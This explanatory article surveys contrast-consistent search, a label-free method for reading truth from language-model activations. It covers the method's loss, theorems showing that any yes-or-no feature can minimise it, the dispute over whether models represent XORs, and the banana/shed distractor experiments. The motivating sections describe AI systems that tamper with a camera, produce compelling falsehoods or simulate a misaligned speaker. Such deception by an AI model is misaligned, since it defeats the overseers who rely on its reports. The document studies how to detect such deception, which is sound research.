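# Distractor features and contrast-consistent search: the experiments and the charge that they were contrived

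## What contrast-consistent search does and what it was said to find

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for judging whether statements are true from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. It needs no examples that a person has marked as true or false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* and reported that it answered yes-or-no questions somewhat better than the same models did when asked directly. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argued in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that CCS finds whichever feature stands out most in the activations, rather than knowledge. A feature is any property of a text that one can read from the activations, such as its sentiment or the presence of a word. Part of their evidence came from prompts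 to which they had added an irrelevant feature, called a distractor, and this evidence was open to the objection that no real dataset looks like those prompts.

### Why read activations instead of asking

Asking a language model questions is the usual way to find out what it knows, but its answers may not reflect that knowledge because its training rewarded something other than truth. A model trained to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions. A chatbot trained to keep people engaged may produce compelling falsehoods, and one trained on human ratings may produce errors that raters miss. Burns and colleagues attributed these problems to the training objective rather than a lack of capability, so they did not expect larger models to fix them.

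Human labels are the usual remedy, and they work as long as the people who write them can tell a right answer from a wrong one. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tested a case where people cannot, which was picking the blog post written by a man from a pair in which a woman wrote the other. Five annotators got 60% right, where guessing gives 50%. A language model using labels it had generated itself got 80%, the same as with the correct labels, but it did worse with the annotators' labels. The annotators' labels were inaccurate even though they were perfectly consistent with one another. The paper uses this task because models are unusually good at it, so the result illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

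Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), of the Alignment Research Center, named the general problem in their report *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it predicts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions, and people approve the plans whose predicted footage looks good. A plan that tampers with the camera also yields good footage. The predictor must have information about the tampering to forecast that footage, and the problem is to get an honest answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" One could train a reporting component on easy cases, where people know the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in that training: a "direct translator", which puts the predictor's information into human terms, and a "human simulator", which predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. They would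 give different answers only in cases that people cannot check. If the people who label the easy cases sometimes make mistakes, training will favour the simulator, since it reproduces the mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a solution that holds in the worst case. Burns and colleagues studied the same problem experimentally, on models that existed in 2022, and used no labels. Because their method never sees human judgements, its training at least does not directly reward copying them.

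### The procedure, on one question

Farquhar and colleagues explain CCS with the question "Are cats mammals?" The experimenter writes two versions, "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻), which form a contrast pair. One is true and the other false, but CCS is given no label for which is which. The experimenter does the same for several hundred other questions.

The model then reads each text, and the experimenter records its activations at the last token (the final word or word-piece) in one chosen layer. This gives a list of numbers for each text, with 1,024 numbers in one of the models that Burns and colleagues used and 4,096 in another. The later steps work on these recorded numbers and don't change the model.

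The two lists for cats differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. Only the second difference is useful. A classifier that detected the word "Yes" would give every x⁺ a score of one and every x⁻ a score of zero. Its scores would be perfectly consistent, but they wouldn't depend on whether the texts were true. To prevent this, the experimenter normalises the activations by subtracting the average for all the x⁺ texts from each x⁺ text's activations, then doing the same separately for the x⁻ texts.

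Suppose, as a made-up example, that each text is represented by a single number. The word "Yes" contributes +5 and "No" contributes −5, and a true text gets a further +1 and a false one −1. "Are cats mammals? Yes" is then 6 and the same question answered "No" is −6, while "Are snakes mammals? Yes" is 4 and its "No" version is −4. The "Yes" texts average 5 and the "No" texts −5. Subtracting each group's average leaves the two true texts at +1 and the two false ones at −1, with the effect of the answer word removed. This works because the correct answer is yes to one question and no to the other. If both correct answers had been yes, the subtraction would also have removed the difference between true and false texts. Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in each of their datasets. They also rescaled the activations, which they found less important. The subtraction was still standard when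 Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) benchmarked CCS against other methods in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

The method then applies a probe, which is a simple classifier. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and uses the sigmoid function to turn the sum into a number between 0 and 1, with a sum of zero giving 0.5. In symbols, p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b), where φ(x) is the normalised list of activations, θ the weights and b the constant. The output p(x) is meant to be the probability that the text x is true.

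The weights begin at random, and training adjusts them to minimise a loss with two terms. With p⁺ for the score of the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the score of the "No" text, the terms for one question are:

consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The consistency term is zero when the two scores add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 to everything, which is why the confidence term asks for at least one score near zero. That term has a cheap solution of its own, a score of zero for every text, and the consistency term rules it out. The loss for the whole dataset is the sum of the two, averaged over all the questions. Here are some possible scores for the cat question, with the arithmetic done:

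| Scores | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Contradictory | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 0.55 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Constant 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Inverted | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The contradictory pair, on which both "Yes" and "No" come out as probably true, has a loss more than twenty times that of the good one. The formula also has a small defect, which is that it gives a pair scored 0.9 and 0.9 a much higher loss (1.45) than a pair scored 0.1 and 0.1 (0.65), though the two are equally inconsistent. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the confidence term with a symmetric one, the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and Schouten and Bloem (2025) kept that version in *LLM Probing with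 Contrastive Eigenproblems*.

Burns and colleagues ran the training ten times from different random starts and kept the run with the lowest loss, which again needs no labels. To answer a question, they averaged the two estimates of the probability of "yes", p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and compared the average with 0.5. The good pair above gives 0.85.

The loss does not determine whether a score of 0.85 favours "true" or "false". The inverted pair in the table has exactly the same loss as the good one, because a probe that labels every true statement false and every false one true is as consistent and as confident as a probe that gets everything right. Someone therefore has to decide which side counts as "true". Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy both ways on the test questions and reported the higher figure. They also described a way to decide without labels. If two statements land on opposite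 sides, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement, and the side where it lands is the false side. This requires a model that handles such compound statements, and they offered it as possible in principle.

Fabien Roger, who re-ran the method in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), pointed out that picking the better side uses one bit of information from the test labels. A method scored this way can never fall below 50%, and even an untrained probe with random weights usually does better. On some of the easier datasets, Roger's random probes averaged 75%. Burns replied that CCS reached about 95% in such cases, with a fifth as many errors, and agreed that later work should compare against random probes.

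Roger also measured the loss of trained probes on questions outside the training set. He compared it with 0.2, the lowest loss a probe can get by giving every text the same score (the "constant 0.4" row). CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than that, often because they scored "Yes" and "No" as both true or both false. Their answers could still be right, since the averaged prediction is correct whenever the correct answer scores higher than the wrong one. The contradictory pair in the table, for example, still gives "yes", though barely. Good accuracy from CCS therefore does not by itself mean that the probe's scores behave like consistent probabilities.

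### What the 2022 experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested six models, among them T5, GPT-J and UnifiedQA (a version of T5 trained to answer questions), on ten datasets that covered sentiment, topic classification, inference between sentences, story completion, reading comprehension and common sense. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (one had only 500), in about nine wordings, and used 60% for training and 40% for testing. The baseline was the model's own answer, adjusted so that its predictions were split evenly between the two options. Without that adjustment the models did about four points worse. As a ceiling, they trained an ordinary probe on the correct labels.

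Averaged over five models, CCS got 71.2% right, compared with 67.2% for asking directly and 83.7% for the labelled probe, which served as a ceiling. CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between asking directly and that ceiling. The average excludes a sixth model, T0, because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. T5 accounted for well over half of the net improvement, rising from 58.8% to 71.5%. GPT-J gained almost six points, UnifiedQA and DeBERTa gained about two each, and RoBERTa lost two. CCS was also less sensitive to prompt wording than direct answers were, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points instead of 6.1.

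In the experiment closest to the method's purpose, Burns and colleagues tried to make the models give false answers by putting a series of absurd answers before each question (the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, telescopes work by eye beams). This had little effect on most of the models. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS accuracy did fall, from 81.0% to 73.5%, when they read the activations from the decoder, the part of UnifiedQA that writes the output. They noted that a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect as the absurd one, so the odd format may have confused the model without inducing it to say what it "knew" to be false, and they did not test a model that was lying.

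They also tested a method that doesn't train a probe, a comparison that became important later. It takes the difference between the two halves of each contrast pair and splits the questions along the direction in which those differences vary most, found with a standard technique called principal component analysis (PCA). This method uses neither term of the loss and scored 70.1%, one point below CCS.

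These results are from 2022, on models that are now old, and averages across datasets hide a lot of variation. On Llama-2-7b, Schouten and Bloem found that CCS reached 99% or 100% accuracy on number comparisons and statements about cities, but 54% on a dataset of inferences between sentences that Burns and colleagues had also used. On another inference dataset, its accuracy at the answer token averaged 71%, with a standard deviation of 14 points across 30 random starts.

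### The claim that few other features are consistent

With 71% accuracy, CCS often finds something that agrees with the right answers, but calling that the model's knowledge requires a further argument. Burns and colleagues argued that a model's representation of truth must be consistent under negation, that searching for consistency is therefore searching for truth, and that the search will not often find something else. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, almost by definition. The rest of the argument depends on their assertion that truth satisfies "consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy".

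The later dispute is about that sentence, which is hedged ("few", "likely") and covers only the features that language models actually represent, not every feature one could define. Burns and colleagues supported it with intuition and indirect evidence. The best of this evidence is that a probe trained on one dataset usually worked on others, even where the answer words differed; training on Amazon reviews alone gave an average accuracy of 71.8% on the other datasets. This is evidence against CCS learning a quirk of each dataset, but not against it learning another feature that all the datasets share, such as what most people would say. The premise is also not obvious, since, as Schouten and Bloem remark, one would expect the same consistency of any variable with two values. Farquhar and colleagues later proved that a probe for any yes-or-no feature of the questions can minimise the CCS loss.

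Burns had raised part of this difficulty himself in December 2022, in a companion essay for alignment researchers. He wrote that the paper did not show how to separate what a model believes from what a human would say, and that he suspected current models represented only the latter. A future model with better than human knowledge might represent both, and CCS might then find the wrong one. He proposed listing the candidate features and checking them. He argued that the features "is this true?" and "would a person think this is true?" both help a model predict text, but that tracking whether Bill Gates in particular would think so helps little unless the prompt mentions him. He therefore expected only a handful of truth-like features. One could find the first with CCS, search again for a consistent feature uncorrelated with it, and continue until none remained. He guessed that choosing among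 the results would take one to three bits of information, and thought that even ten bits, about a thousand candidates, would be manageable.

Burns proposed ways to choose between the candidate features without labels. On a question too hard for any human, the feature for human opinion should give a probability near 50%, while the feature for the model's own view should give a confident answer. Picking out a feature for "what a misaligned AI would say" would be harder. He suggested that such a simulated speaker has to keep track of its own lies, so its activations should predict where the two candidates disagree better than the honest candidate's activations do. All of this assumes that the model represents the truth of claims beyond human knowledge in some simple form, or would do so after a modest change. Burns put the probability of that at 75 to 80%.

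Roger's experiments bear on the listing step. Roger ran CCS repeatedly, each time forcing the new probe to be at right angles to all the earlier ones so that it could not reuse their information. After twenty rounds, accuracy had fallen only slightly. On UnifiedQA, the first probe got 92% and the second got 91%. Since combinations of good probes are often good probes too, Roger estimated that singling one out would take at least twenty bits. Burns did not accept that these were twenty different features. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters, many planes will pass between them, and for his purposes probes that give the same answers are the same probe. The objection is fair, because Roger counted directions without checking how often the probes disagreed. Farquhar and colleagues raised a different worry, that a model may represent the beliefs of many simulated characters,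 each as consistent as the model's own.

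## Why the consistency test accepts any yes-or-no feature

Burns hoped to list the few consistent features in a model and then pick out the right one. This works only if the CCS loss excludes most candidates, but Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss alone excludes none of them. For any division of the questions into two groups, some probe reaches the lowest possible loss with an output that shows only which group a question belongs to. The proof takes a few lines, but it is harder to determine whether a linear probe, the kind CCS trains, can behave like the probe in the proof. Trying to answer that question led to a dispute about what language models store in their activations.

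### The two theorems

Theorem 1 concerns any function h that gives each question q the value 0 or 1. The value could be the correct answer, but it could also record whether the question contains the letter z, or the result of a coin toss. Given such a function, define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

According to the theorem, this probe has the lowest possible CCS loss, and its averaged prediction for every question equals h(q). Substituting the two scores into the formulas proves it:

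consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence = [the smaller of h and 1 − h]² = 0

averaged prediction = ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h

Since h is either 0 or 1, one of h and 1 − h is always 0, so the confidence term is zero. No probe can have a loss below zero because both terms are squares. A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a trained probe can approach zero loss but not reach it.

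Farquhar and colleagues designed an experiment around the theorem. They took prompts that ask for the sentiment of a movie review and end in an answer word, "positive" or "negative". After the answer word they added "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. If h is 1 for the shed reviews and 0 for the banana reviews, the probe in the theorem scores every shed pair (1, 0) and every banana pair (0, 1). Its loss is zero, and it classifies a review as positive whenever the prompt ends in "Shed".

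This probe does more than detect the word "Shed". Both halves of a pair end in the same added word, so a detector would score every shed pair (1, 1) and every banana pair (0, 0). On a shed pair it would treat "positive" and "negative" as both correct, which adds 1 to the consistency term and 1 to the confidence term. On a banana pair it would treat both as wrong, which adds 1 to the consistency term only. Its average loss would be 1.5, six times that of a probe that answers 0.5 to everything, and its averaged prediction would be 0.5 for every review. The loss therefore penalises a probe that gives both halves of a pair the same confident score, but not one that combines a property of the question with the answer word, whatever the property is.

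Burns and colleagues typically trained on 600 questions from a dataset. There are 2⁶⁰⁰ ways to sort these into two groups, a number with 181 digits, and each way has a probe with zero loss. One of these probes matches the correct answers, and another gives the exact reverse.

Real probes never reach zero, so one might still hope that the probe for truth has a lower loss than its rivals among the imperfect probes that training produces. Theorem 2 removes that hope as far as the loss is concerned. Take any probe p, however good or bad, and let f(q) be its answer to question q: 1 if the averaged prediction is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Let g be any function that gives each question a 0 or a 1. Then the probe

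p′(x) = p(x) ⊕ [f(q) ⊕ g(q)]

has exactly the same loss as p, and its answers are those of g. The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two things is true. Farquhar and colleagues extend it to scores between 0 and 1 with the formula a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a, so combining a score with 0 leaves it alone and combining it with 1 turns it into one minus itself.

The construction compares p's answer to each question with the answer g assigns. Where they agree, it keeps both scores. Where they disagree, it replaces each score with one minus that score. For example, if p scores a pair 0.9 and 0.2, its answer is "yes". If g assigns "no", the new scores are 0.1 and 0.8. In both cases, the sum of the two scores differs from one by 0.1, so the consistency term is 0.01, and the score closest to 0 or 1 is 0.1 away, so the symmetric confidence term is also 0.01. The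 total stays at 0.02, while the averaged prediction moves from 0.85 to 0.15.

The theorem needs the symmetric version of the loss, because the original gives the first pair a loss of 0.05 and the second only 0.02. The original loss still doesn't identify the right answer, because swapping the two scores, as in the inverted pair earlier, reverses the answer without changing the loss.

### What the proofs leave open

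Both proofs assume that a probe can assign any score to any text, but a CCS probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. When the model has 4,096 activations per text and the training set has only 600 pairs, a weighted sum can still usually reproduce any sorting of the training questions, even one made by coin toss. A fit to random labels would not carry over to new questions. For a probe to classify new questions by h, the model has to represent h in a form that a weighted sum can pick up.

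The theorems refute an argument that readers could easily take from the 2022 paper, that minimising the loss leads to truth because of what the loss measures. The claim Burns and colleagues made was weaker. It covered only features that a language model represents, so a coin toss that the model knows nothing about is not a counterexample to it.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they proved the unwanted probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training finds them. Which probe training produces depends on what they call inductive biases, the tendencies that come from the prompt, the training algorithm and the choice of model. They know of no argument that these tendencies favour truth. Every learning method relies on inductive biases for questions outside its training set, but correct labels at least rule out all the features that disagree with them on the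 training questions, whereas the CCS loss rules out none of them even there. After the theorems, defending CCS therefore required empirical evidence that the features language models represent, and that training selects, tend to be the right ones.

### Why normalisation does not remove the distractor

The paper reported that CCS probes often learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed". In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Sam Marks (2024) describes doubting that some of these results were possible. Marks, who had built datasets for studying how models represent true and false statements, had raised the matter in an online discussion with the researchers.

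His doubt began with the observation that a plain word detector has a high loss, so CCS should not settle on one. The low-loss probe of Theorem 1 needs to score "positive. Shed" high and "negative. Shed" low, so it must use the answer word. But CCS normalises the activations to remove the answer word. If the activations are a sum of separate contributions from the answer word and the added word, normalisation removes the answer word's contribution and makes the two halves of each pair identical. Every linear probe must then give both halves the same score, and its loss is lowest when it scores everything near 0.5. In that case, CCS could not have learned to distinguish banana from shed.

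Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, answered that the activations also contain a contribution that depends on the combination of the two words. This contribution is the XOR of "the answer word is *negative*" and "the added word is *Shed*", so it is 1 when exactly one of them is true. The table gives the value of each feature, before and after normalisation, for the four possible endings of a prompt.

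| Prompt ends in | "Negative" | "Shed" | XOR | "Negative", normalised | "Shed", normalised | XOR, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Shed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +½ | +½ |
| negative. Shed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +½ | −½ |
| positive. Banana | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −½ | −½ |
| negative. Banana | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −½ | +½ |

In the "Negative" column, the two "positive" rows average 0 and the two "negative" rows average 1, so subtracting the averages makes every entry 0. In the XOR column both averages are ½, because each answer word occurs with "Shed" half the time and with "Banana" half the time. Subtracting ½ shifts the entries but keeps the difference between them. A probe that puts a large weight on the last column gives scores near 1, 0, 0 and 1 down the rows, which match the zero-loss probe's scores of (1, 0) for shed pairs and (0, 1) for banana pairs.

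The two words don't need to appear equally often. If 90% of the prompts ended in "Shed", the normalised XOR would be +0.1 and −0.1 for a shed pair and −0.9 and +0.9 for a banana pair, so the signs would be the same as with an even split. Normalisation deletes the XOR only when every prompt ends in the same word, because the XOR then carries the same information as the answer word.

Shah pointed out that normalising harder, so that XORs with the answer word disappear too, would remove what CCS is looking for. This can be seen by replacing "the added word is *Shed*" with "the review is positive" in the table. For a positive review, the XOR is 1 if the answer word is "positive" and 0 if it is "negative". For a negative review, these values are swapped, so the XOR is 1 whenever the completed text is correct. The truth of a completed text is therefore the XOR of its answer word with a property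 of the question, and the banana feature has the same form. An experimenter who knew about the added words could delete the distractor and keep the truth by subtracting the averages of the shed prompts and the banana prompts separately, but CCS is meant for cases in which nobody knows what the distractors are.

The same arithmetic applies to the PCA method, which works on the difference between the two halves of a pair. The added word is the same in both halves, so it cancels, and normalisation has already removed the average effect of the answer word. The difference then contains only properties of the question combined with the answer word. These include the correct answer and every distractor that the model represents in this way. Marks had found the PCA results less puzzling than the CCS results for a related reason. If the model does not encode the added word strictly additively, some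 trace of it can survive in the difference.

### Whether language models represent XORs

Shah's explanation works only if the model stores the XOR separately, because a linear probe cannot compute it from the two words. The probe would need weights u and v and a constant b such that u + b and v + b are positive while b and u + v + b are negative. Adding the first two makes u + v + 2b positive, but adding the last two makes it negative. With the two words alone, a probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75% when they are equally common. A linear probe can compute "and" and "or", since each needs only a weighted sum of the two features and a suitable threshold.

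Shah suggested why a model might represent a ⊕ b. With directions in its activations for a, b and a ⊕ b, it could compute any logical function of a and b in later layers with a simple weighted sum. When a statement is followed by "yes" or "no", the XOR is also useful in itself because it indicates whether the answer is correct, as "no" is after a false statement. Shah said he had seen the XOR in plots of the activations that were not in the paper. He guessed that the pattern would recur elsewhere, but called this speculation.

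Marks thought the general claim, that models represent XORs of arbitrary features, was absurd, for two reasons. First, it implies that probes would almost never work outside their training data, and in practice they often do. Suppose one trains a labelled probe for feature a on texts in which feature b is always absent. On those texts a ⊕ b is the same as a, so if the model represented both equally strongly, the probe would put equal weight on each. On texts in which b is present, a ⊕ b is the opposite of a, so the two contributions cancel and the probe does no better than chance. Any difference between training and test texts could act as b. Second, XORs can themselves be combined, so a model with N basic features would represent about 2ᴺ features in all.

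He ran experiments to prove Shah wrong. He used LLaMA-2-13B and two sets of 1,500 statements, one saying that a city is in a given country and one saying that it is not ("The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela"). Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and the other half with "Bob:". He recorded the layer 14 activations at the full stop ending each statement, trained ordinary probes with labels on 80% of the data, and tested them on the rest. He was most interested in the features "begins with Alice" and "contains *not*", because he saw no reason for a model to compute their XOR.

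Probes for the XOR reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. The same happened in the other cases he tried, which included putting the names at the end and using model-generated text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". In the experiment closest to CCS, he split the statements into those with "not" and those without it, and subtracted each group's average activations from that group, as normalisation does for the two answer words. A probe could no longer detect "not", but it could still detect the XOR of "not" with "Alice" and the XOR of "not" with the truth of the statement. He concluded that Shah had been right and he had been wrong.

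This result answers the objection that the banana result was impossible, though Farquhar and colleagues had observed the effect most clearly in a different model, Chinchilla. It also shows less than the phrase "the model represents XORs" suggests, because Marks counted a feature as represented if some linear probe could classify it accurately, whether or not the model used it. He trained his probes with labels, so they show that the XOR can be found with labels, but not that a method without labels will find it.

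### Explanations and doubts

Marks had evidence that models represent XORs, and an argument that if they do, probes should fail on new kinds of text. But probes often work on new kinds of text. Most attempts to explain this rely on salience, meaning how strongly a feature separates the activations. In Marks's PCA plots, "not" varied along the first principal component and "Alice" along the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards. If a is much more salient than a ⊕ b, a probe for a will put most of its weight on a, and will often still work when b changes.

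The XORs depend on something the model learned in training. A network that mixes its inputs through many layers might by chance have a direction that matches the XOR, so Marks tested this by shuffling the model's weights, which destroys what it has learned but keeps the overall statistics. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not", but the probe for their XOR did no better than the 75% accuracy achievable without an XOR feature. Fabien Roger, whose experiments on CCS preceded the dispute, added a qualification from a test on small random networks. In these, the XOR was absent when each input feature appeared once and present when the input held many copies of each. Large language models do store information redundantly, but Roger was not sure that they do so enough to produce the XORs.

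Marks leaned towards a different account. A model may have a feature for "the first name is Michael and the last name is Jordan", since that combination means something. A probe can then build the XOR of the two names by adding the two single features and subtracting the joint one twice. A joint feature for "Alice" and "not" is unlikely, but many features that each correlate slightly with the combination could together serve the same purpose. Marks thought this was the most probable explanation, but was still surprised that it would give nearly perfect accuracy. One commenter proposed a more mechanical version, in which the model computes each feature a little differently depending on whether the other is present, because the two compete for the same components. A probe can use even a small difference if it is systematic.

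In other explanations, the XORs are useful. The early layers of a model have no information about which combinations the later layers will need, so they might compute many and leave most of them unused. Shah thought that both kinds of explanation were partly true, and that either would make XORs of many features rarer or weaker than XORs of two. That would answer the counting argument, because a model with 1,000 basic features has only about half a million pairs, far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

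Shah questioned whether "Alice" and "not" were as arbitrary a pair as Marks believed, because negation reverses the truth of a statement and a model might routinely combine "not" with everything else. Marks agreed that this was a sensible hypothesis and offered the XOR of "true" and "banana" as a cleaner example. Several readers noticed that some probes had scored well below 50%, which should not happen with a fair test. Marks traced this to his small datasets. If exactly half of the statements about India are true and the training set happens to get more of the true ones, the test set has more false ones, and the probe learns a rule that is wrong on the test set. He repeated the experiment with 10,000 texts as a check.

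The most direct challenge came from a commenter who tried a similar experiment on an unnamed internal model, using Amazon reviews instead of the city statements. Probes for "Alice" and for the review's sentiment each scored above 90%, but the probe for their XOR reached at most 75%, depending on the layer. A probe with access to the two features but not their XOR could score about as well. The result is weak evidence by itself, since the commenter had low confidence in it and Marks had not yet tried to reproduce it. But it involves sentiment, as the banana experiment did, and it is a reason not to assume that every pair of features has a readable XOR in every model.

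If XORs are common, it is also less clear what the successes of CCS in 2022 showed. Marks had never understood how the small models in those experiments could handle such complicated prompts. He suggested that the XOR of "the review contains *great*" and "the answer word is *positive*" would be a good guide to whether the answer is correct, and that a probe could use it even if the model had not judged the review. On a sentiment dataset, this feature would raise the accuracy of CCS and look like knowledge.

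Marks and Shah still disagreed about how much trouble such features would cause. Marks thought that researchers might be able to deal with truth-like features such as "true according to Alice", because there are not too many of them, but not with arbitrary combinations of everything a model represents. Shah thought "true according to Alice" was more natural for a model to represent, and expected the odder XORs to have little salience. The XOR of a random word and an answer word is a very odd feature, but in the banana and shed prompts it was salient enough for many of the CCS probes to learn it.

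## What happened when researchers planted a distractor

The theorems leave open whether a linear probe, trained in the ordinary way, will learn the wrong feature. Farquhar and colleagues added a distractor feature to ordinary datasets and checked whether CCS and similar methods learned it instead of the right answer. They ran three experiments, each with a less artificial distractor than the last: a random word, an opinion that a character called Alice states outright, and an opinion implied by Alice's earlier answers. On their main model, the methods failed almost completely in the first two experiments. In the third, only CCS failed, and only in about half of its runs. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, repeated all three on smaller models. They reproduced the first result, got a weaker version of the second and could not reproduce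 the third.

### The shared design

Farquhar and colleagues used three datasets from the 2022 paper. IMDb contains positive and negative film reviews, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage. DBpedia contains short texts on fourteen kinds of topic, such as companies, animals and films. Its prompt offers the correct topic and a randomly chosen wrong one, and the answer is "1" or "2". The researchers dropped the other seven datasets for legal reasons or because the 2022 methods had done badly on them.

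They used three models. Burns and colleagues had tested one of them, T5-11B, which has 11 billion parameters. T5-FLAN-XXL is the same model after further training to follow instructions. Chinchilla-70B, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, was not trained to follow instructions. The main results come from activations in layer 30 of Chinchilla's 80 layers.

Each experiment compares two prompts that contain the same questions. The default prompt resembles those of the 2022 paper, and the modified prompt adds the distractor. The experimenters ran three methods that use no labels, CCS, PCA and k-means, on the activations from each prompt. K-means sorts points into two groups so that each point lies close to the average of its own group. Like PCA, it works on the difference between the two halves of a contrast pair. The paper's two other tests, one of ordinary changes in wording and one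 of how often CCS and PCA agree, add no distractor.

For comparison, Farquhar and colleagues added an untrained probe with random weights and a probe trained on the correct labels. The labelled probe is meant to show how much an ideal method could read from the activations, but it is a weak guide here because they report its accuracy on the questions it trained on, where a probe can fit almost any labels.

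They ran each method 50 times with different random seeds and reported every run. For CCS, the seed determines only the probe's starting weights. Reporting every run shows how much the outcome depends on chance. But CCS's inventors kept only the run with the lowest loss, so reporting every run does not show what their procedure would have returned.

The first two experiments measure each run's accuracy on both the correct answer and the distractor. Each question is randomly assigned one version of the distractor, so the distractor agrees with the correct answer about half the time. A probe that follows the distractor perfectly scores 100% on the distractor and about 50% on the correct answer. A probe that follows the correct answer perfectly has the opposite scores, and a probe that follows neither scores about 50% on both.

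### Banana and shed

The default prompt for IMDb gives a review and ends with "Between positive and negative, the sentiment of this example is", followed by "positive" or "negative". The modified prompt adds "Banana" or "Shed" at the end, so the experimenters read the activations at the last token of the added word.

With the default prompt on Chinchilla, CCS, PCA and k-means all classified the reviews' sentiment well. With the modified prompt, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. PCA and k-means instead distinguished banana prompts from shed prompts with high accuracy. The CCS runs split into two groups, and only one group distinguished these prompts with 100% accuracy. All the CCS runs used the same data and loss function, so the difference came from their starting weights.

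Many of the runs in the second group had not found the sentiment either. In an interview, Filan (2024) asked Vikrant Varma, one of the paper's three joint first authors, what these probes had learned, and Varma did not know. The team had looked at how the probes divided the examples and tried to describe the two sets in words, without much success. Filan also thought the plot showed some runs still recovering the sentiment with 85 to 90% accuracy, although the paper describes accuracy on sentiment as chance.

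Varma attributed the split to the difficulty of optimising the CCS loss. The loss has many local minima, which are solutions that no small adjustment of the weights improves, and training ends in one near its starting point. He recalled an experiment by another researcher, whose name he was unsure of, that used labels to find the direction that best separates true statements from false ones. The CCS probes pointed in quite different directions, even though they classified well. On this account, a probe that starts near the banana direction ends up there, while one that starts elsewhere may end up at a direction nobody can identify.

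Burns and colleagues' rule of keeping the run with the lowest loss might have selected the distractor over the sentiment. When Filan asked whether the runs with lower loss were more likely to have found the sentiment, Varma said he thought they had found the distractor, which separates the texts more cleanly in plots of the activations. Filan suggested that a model can tell which of two words ends a text more reliably than it can judge a review, and that a cleaner feature gives a probe more confident scores. The paper doesn't report loss by type of run, so this rests on Varma's recollection.

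The plots also show that the activations still encoded sentiment. When Farquhar and colleagues projected the activations onto the three main directions of variation, the texts fell into a banana group and a shed group, with a fainter division between positive and negative reviews. The methods found the stronger division, between banana and shed.

A single irrelevant word was surprisingly prominent in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Varma told Filan that this was because the model had learned only to continue text from the internet. Some of that text looks normal until a random word appears, after which it may repeat the word over and over or turn into nonsense. An unexpected word is therefore strong evidence about what comes next, so a model without further training will represent it strongly. Varma expected instruction-tuned models to be harder to distract.

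The other models and datasets support him to some extent. T5-FLAN-XXL, the instruction-tuned model, was more resistant to the added words, and the methods could often still find the right answer. Some of its CCS runs nevertheless learned to distinguish "banana" from "shed". T5-11B behaved much like Chinchilla on IMDb and BoolQ, with lower accuracies. On DBpedia, every unsupervised method scored about 50% on T5-11B even without the added words, so the words did not cause the failure.

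Chinchilla's results on BoolQ were roughly the same as on IMDb, but the methods had not done well on BoolQ even with the default prompt. On DBpedia, the main direction of variation separated the texts by which choice was correct, and the added word came second. PCA and k-means therefore kept finding the correct answer, while CCS found it in some runs and the added word in others. With the same two words, PCA had failed to find the correct answer on IMDb, which suggests that the outcome depends on how strongly the model represents the right answer as well as on the distractor.

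Of the three results, the best supported comes from Laurito and colleagues, who repeated the experiment on IMDb while developing a repair for CCS. Their main model was Mistral-7B, which has about a tenth as many parameters as Chinchilla, and they used pairs of randomly chosen words. They trained 50 probes on 70% of the reviews and tested them on the rest. CCS averaged 53% on sentiment and PCA 51%, and probes on five other small models gave comparable results. A probe trained with labels got 94%, so the activations still contained the sentiment, which the 2023 ceiling could not establish. In one comparison, every CCS probe followed the added word, whereas Farquhar and colleagues had seen the probes split into two groups.

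### Alice's stated opinion

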